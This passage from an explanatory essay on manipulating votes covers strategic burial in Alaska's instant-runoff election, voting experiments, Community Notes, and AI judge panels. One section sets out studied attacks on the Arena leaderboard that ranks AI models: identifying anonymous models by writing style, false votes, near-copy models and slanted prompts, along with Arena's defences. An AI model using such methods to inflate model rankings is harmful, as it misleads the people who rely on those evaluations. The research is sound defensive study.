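| Majority winner if there is one, otherwise instant-runoff | 98% | 95% |
| Maximin | 85% | 95% |
| Baldwin | 84% | 95% |
| Plurality | 77% | 90% |
| Black | 77% | 95% |
| Approval voting | 72% | 95% |
| Borda count | 62% | 95% |
| Adding up the ratings | 18% | 100% |

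By this measure, instant-runoff therefore resists lying with only a slight loss in the quality of the winner. Adding up ratings is ideal if everyone is honest, but some group could gain by lying in 82% of cases. The elections overlap heavily because each survey supplies many sets of three, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent elections would. But American surveys produced a very similar pattern.

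None of these tests used a small panel. Every Netflix profile has at least 1,000 raters, and the median German survey had 1,012 respondents. With ten raters, the best option will more often lack a clear lead by chance, so instant-runoff would probably be safe in fewer than 96% of cases.

### Instant-runoff's strength and its failure in Alaska

Instant-runoff resists manipulation best, but it also rejected Alaska's majority winner. Whenever it rejects a majority winner, the voters who prefer that option to the actual winner can elect it by ranking it first, so elections like Alaska's belong to the 4% of cases in which instant-runoff was not safe from manipulation. Lying would have helped the majority winner in Alaska, whereas under a Condorcet rule, when there is a majority winner, a successful lie can only make it lose.

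A natural compromise is to elect the majority winner if there is one and use instant-runoff otherwise. Green-Armytage and colleagues prove that for almost all well-known rules, adding this first step never creates an opportunity for manipulation where there was none. With three options, groups can manipulate the combined rule in exactly the same profiles as instant-runoff alone.

On Alaska's honest ballots, the combined rule elects Begich, the majority winner. If 18,800 of the 47,407 voters who ranked Peltola, Begich, Palin had buried Begich below Palin, Palin would have beaten him by one vote, creating a cycle. The rule would then have fallen back on instant-runoff, and Peltola would have won. Blocking Begich this way takes more than seven times as many voters as the 2,582 Palin voters needed to elect him under instant-runoff alone, and Peltola's voters would have needed to know that they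 could create a cycle.

If all 47,407 of those voters had buried Begich, maximin and ranked pairs would have elected Palin, whom they had all ranked last. Palin would have beaten Begich by 57,215 votes, Begich would still have beaten Peltola by 8,408, and Peltola would still have beaten Palin by 5,240, so Palin's defeat would have been the narrowest of the three. To elect Peltola, those voters would also have needed at least 1,585 of the 3,652 people who ranked Palin first and Peltola second to move Peltola to the top, making Palin's defeat larger than Peltola's.

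The result also depends on how the rule measures a defeat. CIVS's version of ranked pairs counts the votes on the winning side. After the burial, Palin beats Begich with 111,025 votes, Peltola beats Palin with 91,266, and Begich beats Peltola with 87,859. The rule discards Begich's win because it is the weakest of the three and elects Peltola, so the same false ballots succeed without any help from Palin's voters. Anyone who adopts a Condorcet rule and allows incomplete rankings should therefore decide how to measure defeats before the vote.

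### Manipulators with limited information

The tests so far assume that a group knows every ballot and can work out the best set of lies, but real voters know far less. Before Alaska's election, a poll of 1,000 people would have had a margin of error of about three percentage points. Peltola finished ahead of Palin by 51.5% to 48.5%, so Peltola's supporters could not have reliably predicted the winner of that contest from such a poll. Under maximin, the result of that contest could determine whether burying Begich elected Peltola or Palin.

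Simulations on the Netflix and FairVote profiles have therefore also tested a much simpler lie. Everyone who prefers a particular rival to the expected winner puts the rival first and the expected winner last, and leaves the other options in their honest order. They only need to know which option is likely to win and which rival to support. The simulations also tested groups whose members all submit the same ballot.

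On the FairVote profiles, one of these simple schemes worked in every case found where a group could manipulate the Borda count or maximin. Under instant-runoff, only about 4% of profiles were manipulable, and more than three-quarters of those required a more complicated scheme, so simple schemes would have worked in about 1% of profiles or fewer. Computational hardness therefore seems to give the Borda count and maximin little protection in practice.

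The Alaska election was one of the cases in which instant-runoff was easy to manipulate. If everyone who preferred Begich to Peltola had ranked Begich first and Peltola last, Begich would have won.

These simulations still make manipulation look easier than it is. They assume that everyone who prefers the rival takes part and that nobody else reacts. They also try every rival, whereas real voters have to choose one in advance. CIVS warns users that burial can easily backfire by making a weak candidate look like a consensus choice, and advises them to vote sincerely.

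### Were the recorded ballots sincere?

Election records contain what voters reported, which may differ from what they wanted. If 4,205 of the people who ranked Begich above Peltola in Alaska (about 2% of the ballots) actually preferred Peltola, she was the true majority winner, and the record could not reveal it. Film ratings and opinion surveys are better evidence of true preferences in this respect because they don't decide a winner, which is partly why Green-Armytage and colleagues chose surveys.

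The voting rule also affects how people vote. The American and Australian elections nearly all used instant-runoff, and the Scottish ones mostly used its multi-winner version. Instant-runoff gives voters little reason to bury a rival. Green-Armytage and colleagues note that the long-term effects of burial are poorly understood because common single-winner rules don't encourage it. Cycles might therefore be more frequent if these places switched to maximin. CIVS uses Condorcet rules, by default a version of maximin, so burial may have caused some of the cycles in its polls. However, the small number of voters is enough to explain many of them.

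Finally, voters may have an opportunity to manipulate an election and not take it. The 34,049 Alaskans who ranked Palin first and Begich second could have elected Begich instead of Peltola, their last choice, if one in 13 of them had ranked Begich first. They needed only to believe that Palin would lose to Peltola and that Begich would not, which takes no secret plan or knowledge of voting theory. The ballots can't show how many of them saw this and decided to vote for Palin anyway.

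## Laboratory experiments with human voters

The main weakness of recorded ballots is that they don't show what voters really want. Laboratory experiments avoid this because the experimenter sets each participant's preferences by paying them an amount that depends on which option wins. The options are usually colours or letters. Someone who gets $1.60 if Orange wins, $1.20 if Green wins and $0.30 if Blue wins has the true ranking Orange, Green, Blue, so any other ranking they submit is insincere. The experimenter can often also work out which ballot would have earned that person the most, and so whether an insincere ballot helped them.

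### A majority split between two similar options

Forsythe, Rietz and colleagues (1996), in *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections*, used these payoffs to study a problem that Borda raised in 1770. They put 168 people into groups of 14. In each group, four members preferred Orange to Green and four preferred Green to Orange, but all eight liked Blue least. The other six liked Blue best and did not care which of the others won. Head to head, Blue loses to either rival by 8 to 6, and Orange and Green tie, so there is no majority winner. But if everyone votes honestly under plurality rule, Blue wins with six votes to four each for Orange and Green. The experiment tested whether the eight could prevent this.

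Each group voted eight times under one rule, and everyone knew how many people held each set of preferences. In half the sessions, a non-binding poll came before every vote. The table shows how often Blue won, with ties counted as fractions of a win.

| Rule | Without polls | With polls |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 26% | 20% |
| Approval voting | 19% | 15% |
| Borda count | 10% | 11% |

The difference between plurality and the other two rules is only borderline statistically significant. The difference between actual and honest voting is much larger, since Blue would have won every plurality election if everyone had voted honestly. The eight cast about 37% of their plurality votes for their second choice, and these insincere votes were usually the reason Blue lost.

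Polls gave the eight majority voters a way to agree on Orange or Green. In 44 of the 48 plurality polls, either Orange or Green was ahead of the other, and that option then won or tied for first place in all but three of the elections. In the other four polls they were level, and Blue won three of the elections that followed and tied in the fourth. Two groups learned to alternate between electing Orange and Green. *An Experiment on Coordination in Multi-Candidate Elections* (Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues, 1993), which reported an earlier experiment with a similar split, found that the majority candidate listed first on the ballot usually won.

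Under the Borda count, the eight were more inclined to bury each other's favourite, ranking their second choice last on 19% of ballots without polls and 14% with them. Burying is risky because it gives points to Blue. If Blue's supporters are honest and split their second places evenly, three burials among the eight can elect Blue. Without polls, the eight averaged about one and a half burials per vote. They buried more often when Blue had done badly in the previous vote, which is when burying was safest.

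Blue's supporters therefore had a reason to make Blue look weak in the polls. More than two thirds of their poll ballots under the Borda count were blank or misleading, although 95% of their ballots in the real elections were honest. The other voters seem to have ignored these polls. Whether a poll helps raters coordinate or encourages them to bluff can depend on the voting rule.

### What voters know about the others

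Burial was also the lie that could help a voter in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate* (Kube and Puppe, 2009), an experiment with 144 people. Groups of three used the Borda count to choose among four options. One voter's true ranking was A, B, C, D, and the others' were B, A, C, D and C, B, A, D. B is the majority winner, and if everyone votes honestly it wins with 7 points to A's 6 and C's 5. But if the first voter reports A, D, C, B, B drops to 5 points and A wins.

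Only this first voter knew anything about the others. In some sessions this voter knew the others' preferences but not how they would vote, and in others the voter saw their completed ballots. Voters with either kind of information voted honestly 31% of the time, compared with 75% for those who knew only their own preferences.

When voters knew only the others' preferences, most of their lies were meant to guard against the others' mistakes rather than to elect A. About 14% of these voters buried B in a way that would have worked against honest opponents, 24% were honest, and 47% did the opposite of burial by ranking B, their second choice, first. After a successful burial, A leads B and C by only one point, so one unexpected ballot could elect C. If the voter ranks B first instead, B leads by three. This caution was reasonable, because a quarter of the uninformed voters did misreport, and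 it helped the majority winner.

When voters could see the actual ballots, they had only two others to consider and no uncertainty, yet they found a successful manipulation in only about half the cases where one existed. Seeing the ballots didn't significantly change how many people misreported, but it made their false ballots much more effective.

*Predicting Strategic Voting Behavior with Poll Information* (Fairstein, Lauz and colleagues, 2018) analyses data from an earlier experiment by Tal, Meir and Gal, in which 595 people saw a rough poll of three candidates and then cast a plurality vote. They earned 10 cents if their favourite won, 5 if their second choice won and nothing otherwise. About 10–15% always voted honestly. Roughly 40% often switched to their second choice when their favourite was last in the poll, but otherwise voted honestly. The remaining half also tended to switch whenever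 their second choice was leading, even if their favourite was in second place. Only switching away from a favourite in last place could increase a voter's earnings, so much of this insincere voting brought no financial gain.

In *Information and Strategic Voting*, Tyszler and Schram studied plurality votes in which the preferences could form a cycle. They too found that strategic voting depended on what people knew about the others' preferences. Scheuerman, Mattei and colleagues (2020) summarise the study in *Heuristic Strategies in Uncertain Approval Voting Environments* and report that these strategic votes often did not change the winner.

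### Easy and difficult rules

*Strategic, Sincere and Heuristic Voting under Four Election Rules* (Blais, Laslier and colleagues, 2009) compared rules that are easy and hard to manipulate in an experiment with 734 people. Five candidates had positions 1, 6, 10, 14 and 19 on a line from 0 to 20, and each group of 21 or about 63 voters was spread evenly along it. Each voter stood to earn 20 euros or Canadian dollars, minus the distance between their position and the winner's. The centrist candidate, at 10, is the majority winner. Each group voted four times in a row under each rule it tried and saw the result after each vote.

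| Rule | Insincere choices | Centrist elected |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 31% of votes in the first election, 55% in the fourth | 45 of 92 elections |
| Two-round voting | 26% of first-round votes in the first election, 45% in the fourth | 51 of 92 |
| Approval voting | 1.5% of pairs of candidates | 19 of 24 |
| Instant-runoff | About 10% of pairs of candidates | 0 of 16 |

The first two rows exclude voters who were equally close to two candidates. For approval voting, a pair of candidates counts as insincere if the voter approved the one they liked less but not the other. The Leader Rule, under which voters set their approvals by comparing candidates with the front-runner, correctly predicted about 87% of approvals. Groups reliably elected the majority winner only under approval voting, where the centrist won all 12 of the third and fourth elections.

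Instant-runoff would have eliminated the centrist even if every voter had been honest, for the same reason as in Burlington. In a group of 21, at most five voters rank the centrist first. Once the two extreme candidates are out, each moderate has at least eight votes, so the centrist is eliminated next.

Under plurality, voters only need to choose whichever of the two leading candidates they prefer, and by the fourth election 80% of votes fit this rule. Two-round voting can require more thought. A voter at position 7 earns 19 if the candidate at 6 wins, 17 if the centrist wins and 13 if the candidate at 14 wins. If the candidates at 6 and 14 reach the second round, each has an even chance of winning, so the voter earns 16 on average. If the centrist reaches the second round, the centrist will win and the voter earns 17. The voter should therefore vote for the centrist, but 80% of people in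 this position or its mirror image voted for their favourite. Most voters seemed to follow a simpler rule, choosing the candidate they liked best among the top three.

Blais and colleagues conclude that people vote strategically when doing so is easy, use rules of thumb when it is harder, and vote honestly when it is too hard, as under instant-runoff. The last part of this conclusion is doubtful, because many of the ballots may have been insincere. A ranking of five candidates contains ten pairs, so if 10% of pairs are insincere, the average ballot has one pair ranked opposite to the voter's true preference.

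Dellis and Kröger (2024), in *How Do People Vote Under Instant Runoff Voting*, tested the claim directly. Each of their 104 participants voted alongside three computerised voters whose ballots they could see before voting. They faced six situations, with three or four candidates, under both instant-runoff and the Borda count. The candidates were worth $40, $30, $20 and, if there were four, $10. Participants first had to pass a test on how each rule works. The table shows their first attempts at each situation, and a ballot can belong to more than one row.

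| Type of ballot | Instant-runoff | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| One that gave the best expected payoff | 35.4% | 49.2% |
| Completely honest | 20.0% | 18.6% |
| Top two candidates swapped | 38.5% | 28.0% |
| The closest match to the computer's ballots | 23.4% | 22.4% |

About four fifths of ballots were insincere under both rules, but voters were less skilful at manipulating instant-runoff than the Borda count. Under instant-runoff, they cast the ballots that paid best in some situations almost as often when those ballots were wrong (34%) as when they were right (35%). Under the Borda count, the figures were 20% and 49%. The difficulty of voting strategically under instant-runoff does protect it from skilful manipulation, as its supporters argue, but doesn't make people vote honestly.

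In one situation, ranking the candidates honestly was the only best choice under both rules. Under instant-runoff, 22% of people did so, compared with 55% under the Borda count. Picking one of the six possible rankings at random would have produced an honest ballot 17% of the time. Under instant-runoff, 36% swapped their top two candidates, which cut their expected payoff from $27.50 to $25. Swapping is often the best choice under plurality when one's favourite is trailing, so people may have carried over a habit from that simpler rule.

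These percentages don't show how often people would lie in ordinary votes, because Dellis and Kröger chose six situations in which the participant's ballot could change the result. Under the Borda count, an honest ballot was best in only one of them. None of the six has a majority winner, because too many of the contests are tied, so the experiment measures the quality of ballots and not of winners.

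Bassi had groups of five choose among four candidates under plurality, the Borda count or approval voting. People misreported most under the Borda count, but didn't find the ballots that would have served them best. Plurality had the most honest votes and the most well-chosen votes, because an honest vote was often also a well-chosen one. Ianovski and colleagues report that plurality gave participants the highest total payoff but was worse than the other two rules at electing the majority winner.

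Making strategic voting harder does not always reduce it, though people do tend to vote strategically when the best way to do so is obvious. In a 1988 experiment, Roberta Herzberg and Rick Wilson lengthened a series of votes to make it harder to plan for, and found little sign that this consistently reduced strategic voting. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, asked people to divide a budget among several projects. When the group used the average of all proposals, people exaggerated what they wanted in the cases where it was easy to see that this would help. Results were mixed for a version of the median, which should often encourage honesty.

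### Practice

People misreport more when elections are repeated and they can see what their votes achieve. In the elections with five candidates, most plurality votes were honest at first, but by the fourth round most were insincere. Insincere voting also became more useful with practice. In Forsythe and colleagues' plurality elections, the eight majority voters failed to unite behind Orange or Green 14 times, but only three of these failures came in the second half of a series.

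Practice helps less under a difficult rule. Dellis and Kröger had people face each situation twice and showed them the result in between. People who cast a best-paying ballot the first time did so again 92% of the time under the Borda count, but only 61% of the time under instant-runoff. People changed their ballots more often under instant-runoff without earning more. They would have earned more by submitting the ballots they had used under the Borda count.

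### Paid raters

People who label data for AI developers often don't know how the developer will combine their ratings or what the other raters have said, and they usually earn the same whichever answer wins. The closest laboratory comparison is a later session by Kube and Puppe, in which 96 people voted without any information about one another. About three quarters voted honestly. The rest could not have known which lie would help, and Kube and Puppe suggest that some people who make the effort to attend an experiment want to do more than state their preferences. A developer should therefore expect some false reports even from raters with no reason to lie.

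Repetition probably matters less for these raters as well. They may make thousands of comparisons, but if they never see how the trained model changes, they can't learn which false answers work.

Their honesty depends on these conditions, though, not on their character. The 2020 approval voting experiment used 104 workers from Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small tasks. They saw what each candidate was worth to them and how many votes each already had. In many situations, most of them neither approved every candidate with a positive value nor cast the ballot with the highest expected payoff. An earlier study with complete information, *Heuristics in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (Scheuerman, Harman and colleagues, 2019), found that people generally voted strategically but often missed the best strategy, and tended to approve only the few candidates they valued most. Such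 ballots still count as sincere, but they leave out information about the voter's preferences. A developer who shows raters a running score, or pays them according to which answer wins, would recreate the conditions under which people in these experiments misreported their preferences.

### Small groups, small stakes and imposed preferences

The groups in these experiments had between three and about 63 people, except in the polls of larger simulated electorates. In a group of four, one ballot often decides the result, so people have more reason to think about strategy than among thousands. The stakes ranged from a few cents to $40, which may not be enough to make people search hard for the best lie. Higher stakes could lead to fewer mistakes and more successful manipulation.

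Imposed preferences may also make lying easier. Participants have no personal attachment to Orange, whereas a real voter may dislike ranking a party they oppose above one they support. Blais and colleagues note that surveys of real elections find less insincere voting than they found in the laboratory, and suggest that many real voters have one clear favourite and little preference among the rest. Fairstein and colleagues cite research on US primaries in which only about 13% of voters were obviously strategic. The two kinds of study define strategic voting differently, so the figures are not directly comparable.

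Payments also make participants self-interested, so these experiments provide no evidence about hostile raters. None of them used maximin or ranked pairs. They show that some people will bury a majority winner under the Borda count, but not how many would do so under a Condorcet rule.

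## False votes on public rating platforms

Unlike laboratory experimenters, the operators of a public rating website usually don't know who their voters are or what each of them wants, and one visitor can often cast many votes. In a fixed group, insincere raters can't help another option beat the majority winner head-to-head, but on an open website they can keep adding votes for that option.

### How Arena ranks AI models

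Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them or for a tie. The site then reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after that don't count towards the ranking. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Leaderboard Hacking* that such rankings affect publicity, funding and people's choice of model.

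Arena fits the Bradley–Terry model, the formula behind most reward models, to all the votes together. It shows the scores on a scale borrowed from chess, on which a model that leads another by *d* points should win this share of their contests:

1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 10 points means winning 51%.

Because the scores all come from one calculation, a vote between two models can change a third model's score. Suppose there are three models and each pair has met 100 times. B leads A by 51 to 49, and both beat C by 70 to 30, so B ranks first. If someone adds three false votes for C over B, A takes first place, although B still leads A by 51 to 49. B's score falls below A's because B now has a worse record against C than A does.

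This is another example of burial, which works because fitted Bradley–Terry scores rank options roughly as the Borda count would. Fleisig and colleagues based their study's design on this connection and expected Arena's ranking to share the Borda count's known weaknesses.

### How few votes decide first place

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of real votes whose removal would change which model ranks first. They used public data from Arena, several of its specialised rankings, and MT-bench, a separate test in which experts compare answers to 80 prepared questions.

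| Ranking | Votes | Removals that change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

In the first row, two versions of GPT-4 were nearly tied. The second-placed version would have come first without two losses, one to the model in 43rd place and one to the model in 45th.

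The result shows that the lead was so small that minor changes to the votes could have reversed it, including the operator's decisions about which votes to discard. No attacker was involved, and an outsider can't delete other people's votes. The problem isn't limited to chatbots, since removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top team in a similar ranking. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because of its expert raters and carefully designed questions. But it also covers only six models, and the gaps between them may be wider.

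Careless votes have a milder effect. Huang and colleagues describe a study by Zhao and others in which replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

### Simulated attacks

To cast a useful false vote, an attacker has to know which models wrote the answers. Hiding the models' names offers little protection, because their writing styles are recognisable. In tests on 22 models, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that simple statistics about word use could identify a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy.

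The same study, carried out with Arena's developers, estimated how many false votes and prompts an attacker would need to promote a model by voting only when it appears. Moving the second-placed model to first took about 700 votes and 45,000 prompts, and moving the fifth-placed model to first took about 3,100 votes and 206,000 prompts. The attacker needed far more prompts than votes because the chosen model seldom came up.

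Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that an attacker can promote a model by voting even in contests that don't include it, because every vote affects every score. They tested this on a copy of about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models, not on the live site, and found that hundreds of false votes could be enough to improve a model's rank.

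Larger gains required many more false votes. With 20,000 false votes, just over 1% of the total, models rose about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only in contests that included the chosen model. The gain was still five or six places when the chosen model appeared in none of the new contests. Adding 100,000 votes from ordinary users barely reduced the gain. However, the tests used older, weaker models that started at around 92nd place, so the ten-place figure is poor evidence about the contest for first place.

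Fleisig and colleagues also studied the top of the rankings, using about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. By adding up to 10,000 votes, they could raise some models by 20 places, and eight models they promoted reached the top five. A rise of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 votes. These figures are best read as percentages of the existing votes, because if the gaps between scores stay the same, an attacker needs ten times as many false votes to have the same effect on ten times as much data.

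They also tested two attacks that don't require anyone to misreport a preference. One adds near-copies of an existing model to the ranking. If A beats C more reliably than A's rival does, each added copy of C helps A more than it helps the rival. Adding ten copies usually raised a model by one to seven places, but one model rose from 19th to 4th. The Borda count has the same weakness.

The other attack is to choose prompts that favour a particular model. If a model is unusually good in one language, its supporters can write all their prompts in that language and vote honestly. Looking for dishonest votes can't stop them. Each attack could raise some models by 15 to 20 places, and all of them together could raise a model by up to 45.

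### Defences

Min and colleagues tested three defences. Suspending users who cast the same vote many times in a row removed about 80% of the gain from the crudest attack. A statistical test for unusual voters also worked at first, but when attackers mixed in some ordinary votes, it caught only about 20% of them and the attack kept most of its gain.

The third defence discards any vote that contradicts a confident prediction. When the cut-off was a predicted win rate of 70%, the most effective attacks still raised models by six or seven places, down from about ten. The filter also discards honest votes, because a model that wins 70% of honest votes against another still loses the other 30%. Corruption-robust training has a similar problem with raters who sincerely hold minority views.

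Arena already had protection against bots and limits on how fast people could vote, and its developers were adding logins and further checks when the first of these studies appeared. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records several later changes:

- In July 2025 Arena strengthened its limits on repeated prompts, which discard about 10% of votes, and its filter for prompts that try to reveal a model's name, which flags fewer than 4%.
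- In September 2025 it began removing votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns.
- In January 2026 it applied its filters more consistently, which changed the rankings only slightly.
- In March 2026 it limited votes on AI-generated videos to the person who wrote the prompt.

Another change in July 2025 gave more weight to rare pairings, so that heavily tested models don't dominate the calculation. This makes the ranking fairer to new models, but it also makes false votes in those pairings count for more.

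Arena also corrects for biases that involve no bad intent. In May 2026 it began counting votes from contests that it inserts into ordinary chats. In these contests, voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage when a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation. More votes would not have removed either bias, so Arena added terms to its formula to correct for them.

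Arena now publishes each model's rank with the range of ranks it could plausibly hold, given the uncertainty in all the scores. This works well for Huang and colleagues' near-tie, since readers can see that the two models are too close to separate. It doesn't help against an attack, because the range reflects only chance. Thousands of coordinated votes would make it narrower while moving it to the wrong place.

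### Known cases of gaming

The best-documented case on Arena involved a company's submission rather than false votes. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had customised to appeal to human voters. Arena responded that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025), added the publicly available version and changed its policy. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* now requires a company that wants an early public listing to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release.

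Companies may still test several unreleased versions privately and release the one they prefer. Fleisig and colleagues note that Singh and others have called this unfair, and that the extent of the problem is disputed. After 1,000 votes, the minimum for a listing, a model's score typically has a random error of about 11 points. So if a company tests ten equally good versions and picks the highest-scoring one, its score will be about 17 points too high on average. Arena labels such scores preliminary until it has collected enough new votes after the release.

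There is much less evidence of successful vote-rigging. In January 2025, Arena stated that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking. An anonymous forum user has claimed to have rigged votes to profit from bets on the ranking, but nobody has confirmed this. Arena might not notice a careful attack, so the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that none has occurred.

### Agreement between opponents

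Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X, combines votes very differently. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other support it, so approval from most raters isn't enough.

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, set out the formula that X uses to predict rater *u*'s rating of note *n*:

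predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

Here μ is the general tendency to call notes helpful, *i*ᵤ is the rater's leniency and *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness. *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the rater and the note on a single scale of opinion, which might run from left to right. Their product is positive when rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. X's software estimates all these numbers from the ratings alone. The basic rule is to publish a note if *i*ₙ is above 0.4 and *f*ₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

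A simplified calculation shows why a one-sided bloc gains little. Suppose raters on the left have an *f*ᵤ of −1, raters on the right have an *f*ᵤ of 1, and all are equally lenient. Truong and colleagues use 0.17 for μ, the value the software estimates from the real data.

| Left-wing raters | Right-wing raters | Helpfulness, *i*ₙ | Size of *f*ₙ | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% say helpful | 80% say helpful | 0.68 | 0.05 | Yes |
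| All say helpful | None say helpful | 0.33 | 0.50 | No |
| All say helpful | Nobody rates it | 0.14 | 0.69 | No |

In the second row, adding a thousand more left-wing raters would make no difference. The formula predicts that they will approve of a left-wing note, so their approval isn't evidence that the note is helpful. In the third row, the ratings could mean that the note is helpful or merely that it suits the left. The software penalises large values of *i*ₙ five times as heavily as large values of *f*ₙ, so it attributes five sixths of the approval to shared opinion.

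### Blocking useful notes

A bloc can stop a note much more easily than it can get one published. Suppose 70% of left-wing raters and 60% of right-wing raters find a note helpful, which gives it a helpfulness of 0.48. If a third of the right-wing raters who find it helpful say they don't, support on the right falls to 40%, helpfulness falls to 0.38, and the note stays hidden. With equal numbers on each side, only 10% of all raters have voted falsely.

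Truong and colleagues tested this by running X's published code on simulated ratings. Each test had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, spread across the notes as unevenly as they are on X. Because the researchers had set each note's true helpfulness, they could count the software's mistakes.

Even when every rater was honest, 30–40% of useful notes stayed hidden in favourable conditions, and more than 80% did when raters differed greatly in leniency. This is partly because most raters see few of the notes. In a smaller test where every rater rated every note, the software hid only 1.3% of the useful ones.

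When about 12% of raters dishonestly and independently marked down every note that deserved publication, no useful notes were published. To exclude unreliable raters, X ignores those whose ratings match the software's verdicts less than two thirds of the time. This worked well when there were few dishonest raters, but at about 12% they shifted the verdicts so much that their own ratings appeared reliable.

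A coordinated group that marked down only one side's notes could hide nearly all of them without affecting the other side's. The group needed to make up about 20% of raters in the conditions most favourable to the platform, but as few as 5% when honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side.

These percentages are easier to reach in a simulation than on X. The data that Truong and colleagues used to design their tests contain about 1.15 million raters, so 5% would be nearly 58,000 accounts. The simulated attackers also knew exactly which notes deserved publication. However, a real group could concentrate on a few important notes, which would take far fewer accounts.

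Records from X confirm that most notes stay hidden, but they don't show that attackers are responsible. Truong and colleagues report that X published only 8.3% of the notes written between January 2021 and January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours. Many of the unpublished notes may have deserved rejection, but another study they cite found that 74% of misleading posts with an accurate note never displayed it.

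Truong and colleagues also cite reports that some people on X mark notes down for political reasons. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that ratings became more polarised after X displayed a note. But the data could not show whether the cause was individual bias, ordinary partisan disagreement or an organised campaign, each of which would need a different remedy.

A sudden fall in the number of published notes on one side could be a sign of an organised campaign. In the simulations, the share of targeted notes that the software published fell from about 20% to 1%. To use this signal, X would need a reliable way to tell which side each note is on, but Truong and colleagues found that the software's own estimates can be too inaccurate for that.

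## Panels of AI judges

Human comparisons of chatbot answers are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use other language models to make them. They usually show a model a prompt and two answers in random order and ask which is better. The verdict may help rank models or replace a human label in training. A common precaution, described in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), is to ask several judges and keep a comparison only if enough of them agree.

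Panels that choose between two answers normally take a majority vote, sometimes with a higher threshold such as three quarters. When judges rank several answers, any of the usual voting rules can combine the rankings, but developers have rarely tried most of them. *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024) surveyed 52 systems in which several language models work together, and found that most let one model decide or used plurality voting.

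Judges can also score an answer for qualities such as correctness and clarity, and panels usually average these scores. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, point out that some failures do not average out. For example, software that cannot read a judge's output may record zeros, which happened with up to a third of the multilingual prompts for the smallest of their 13 judges. Acharya and colleagues replace the average with the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' scores. For a single quality, this is the ordinary median. When they corrupted scores as if judges had confused one quality with another, the geometric median's error was about 19% lower than the average's. Its advantage was much larger when the corrupted scores were well outside the scale, but a simple range check would catch those too. Averaging worked best when the errors were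 small and random.

### Nine judges, two effective votes

The jury theorem says that a large panel is almost certain to be right only if its members make independent errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far AI judges fall short of this independence. The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets that have 100 human labels per item, and Kohli counted the most common human label as correct. For MNLI and SNLI, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two explanations.

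On MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 would mean identical errors. A formula from survey sampling converts this into an *effective number of votes*. If *k* judges have equally variable errors with an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ times as large as it would be with uncorrelated errors. Dividing *k* by this factor gives the number of independent judges whose average would vary just as much:

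*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

Adding similar judges barely helps. Five are worth 1.95 votes, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Kohli also tested the panel on RewardBench, a collection of paired chatbot answers in which one answer is known to be better. The right-hand column gives an estimate of how accurate the majority would have been if the same judges had made independent errors.

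| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel majority | Best single judge | Majority with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The comparison with the best judge favours that judge, because Kohli needed the correct labels to identify it. The average judge was right 67.5% of the time on MNLI, so the panel was still 4.5 points more accurate than a randomly picked judge would be on average.

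More sophisticated weighting did little to close the gap. Giving more weight to more accurate judges raised the MNLI figure to 72.2% and left the other three unchanged. A standard method that estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone closed about a tenth of the gap on AlphaNLI, but did worse than a plain majority on MNLI. Weights based on the correlations closed a fifth of the gap on RewardBench and lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI. Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can overcome the correlation goes a little too far, because giving all the weight to the best judge is also a weighting scheme and would close nearly half the gap on SNLI.

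Shared errors also make agreement weaker evidence that the majority is right. The table shows how often the majority was right on MNLI for each split of the nine votes between two labels.

| Votes | Items | Majority right | Expected with independent errors |
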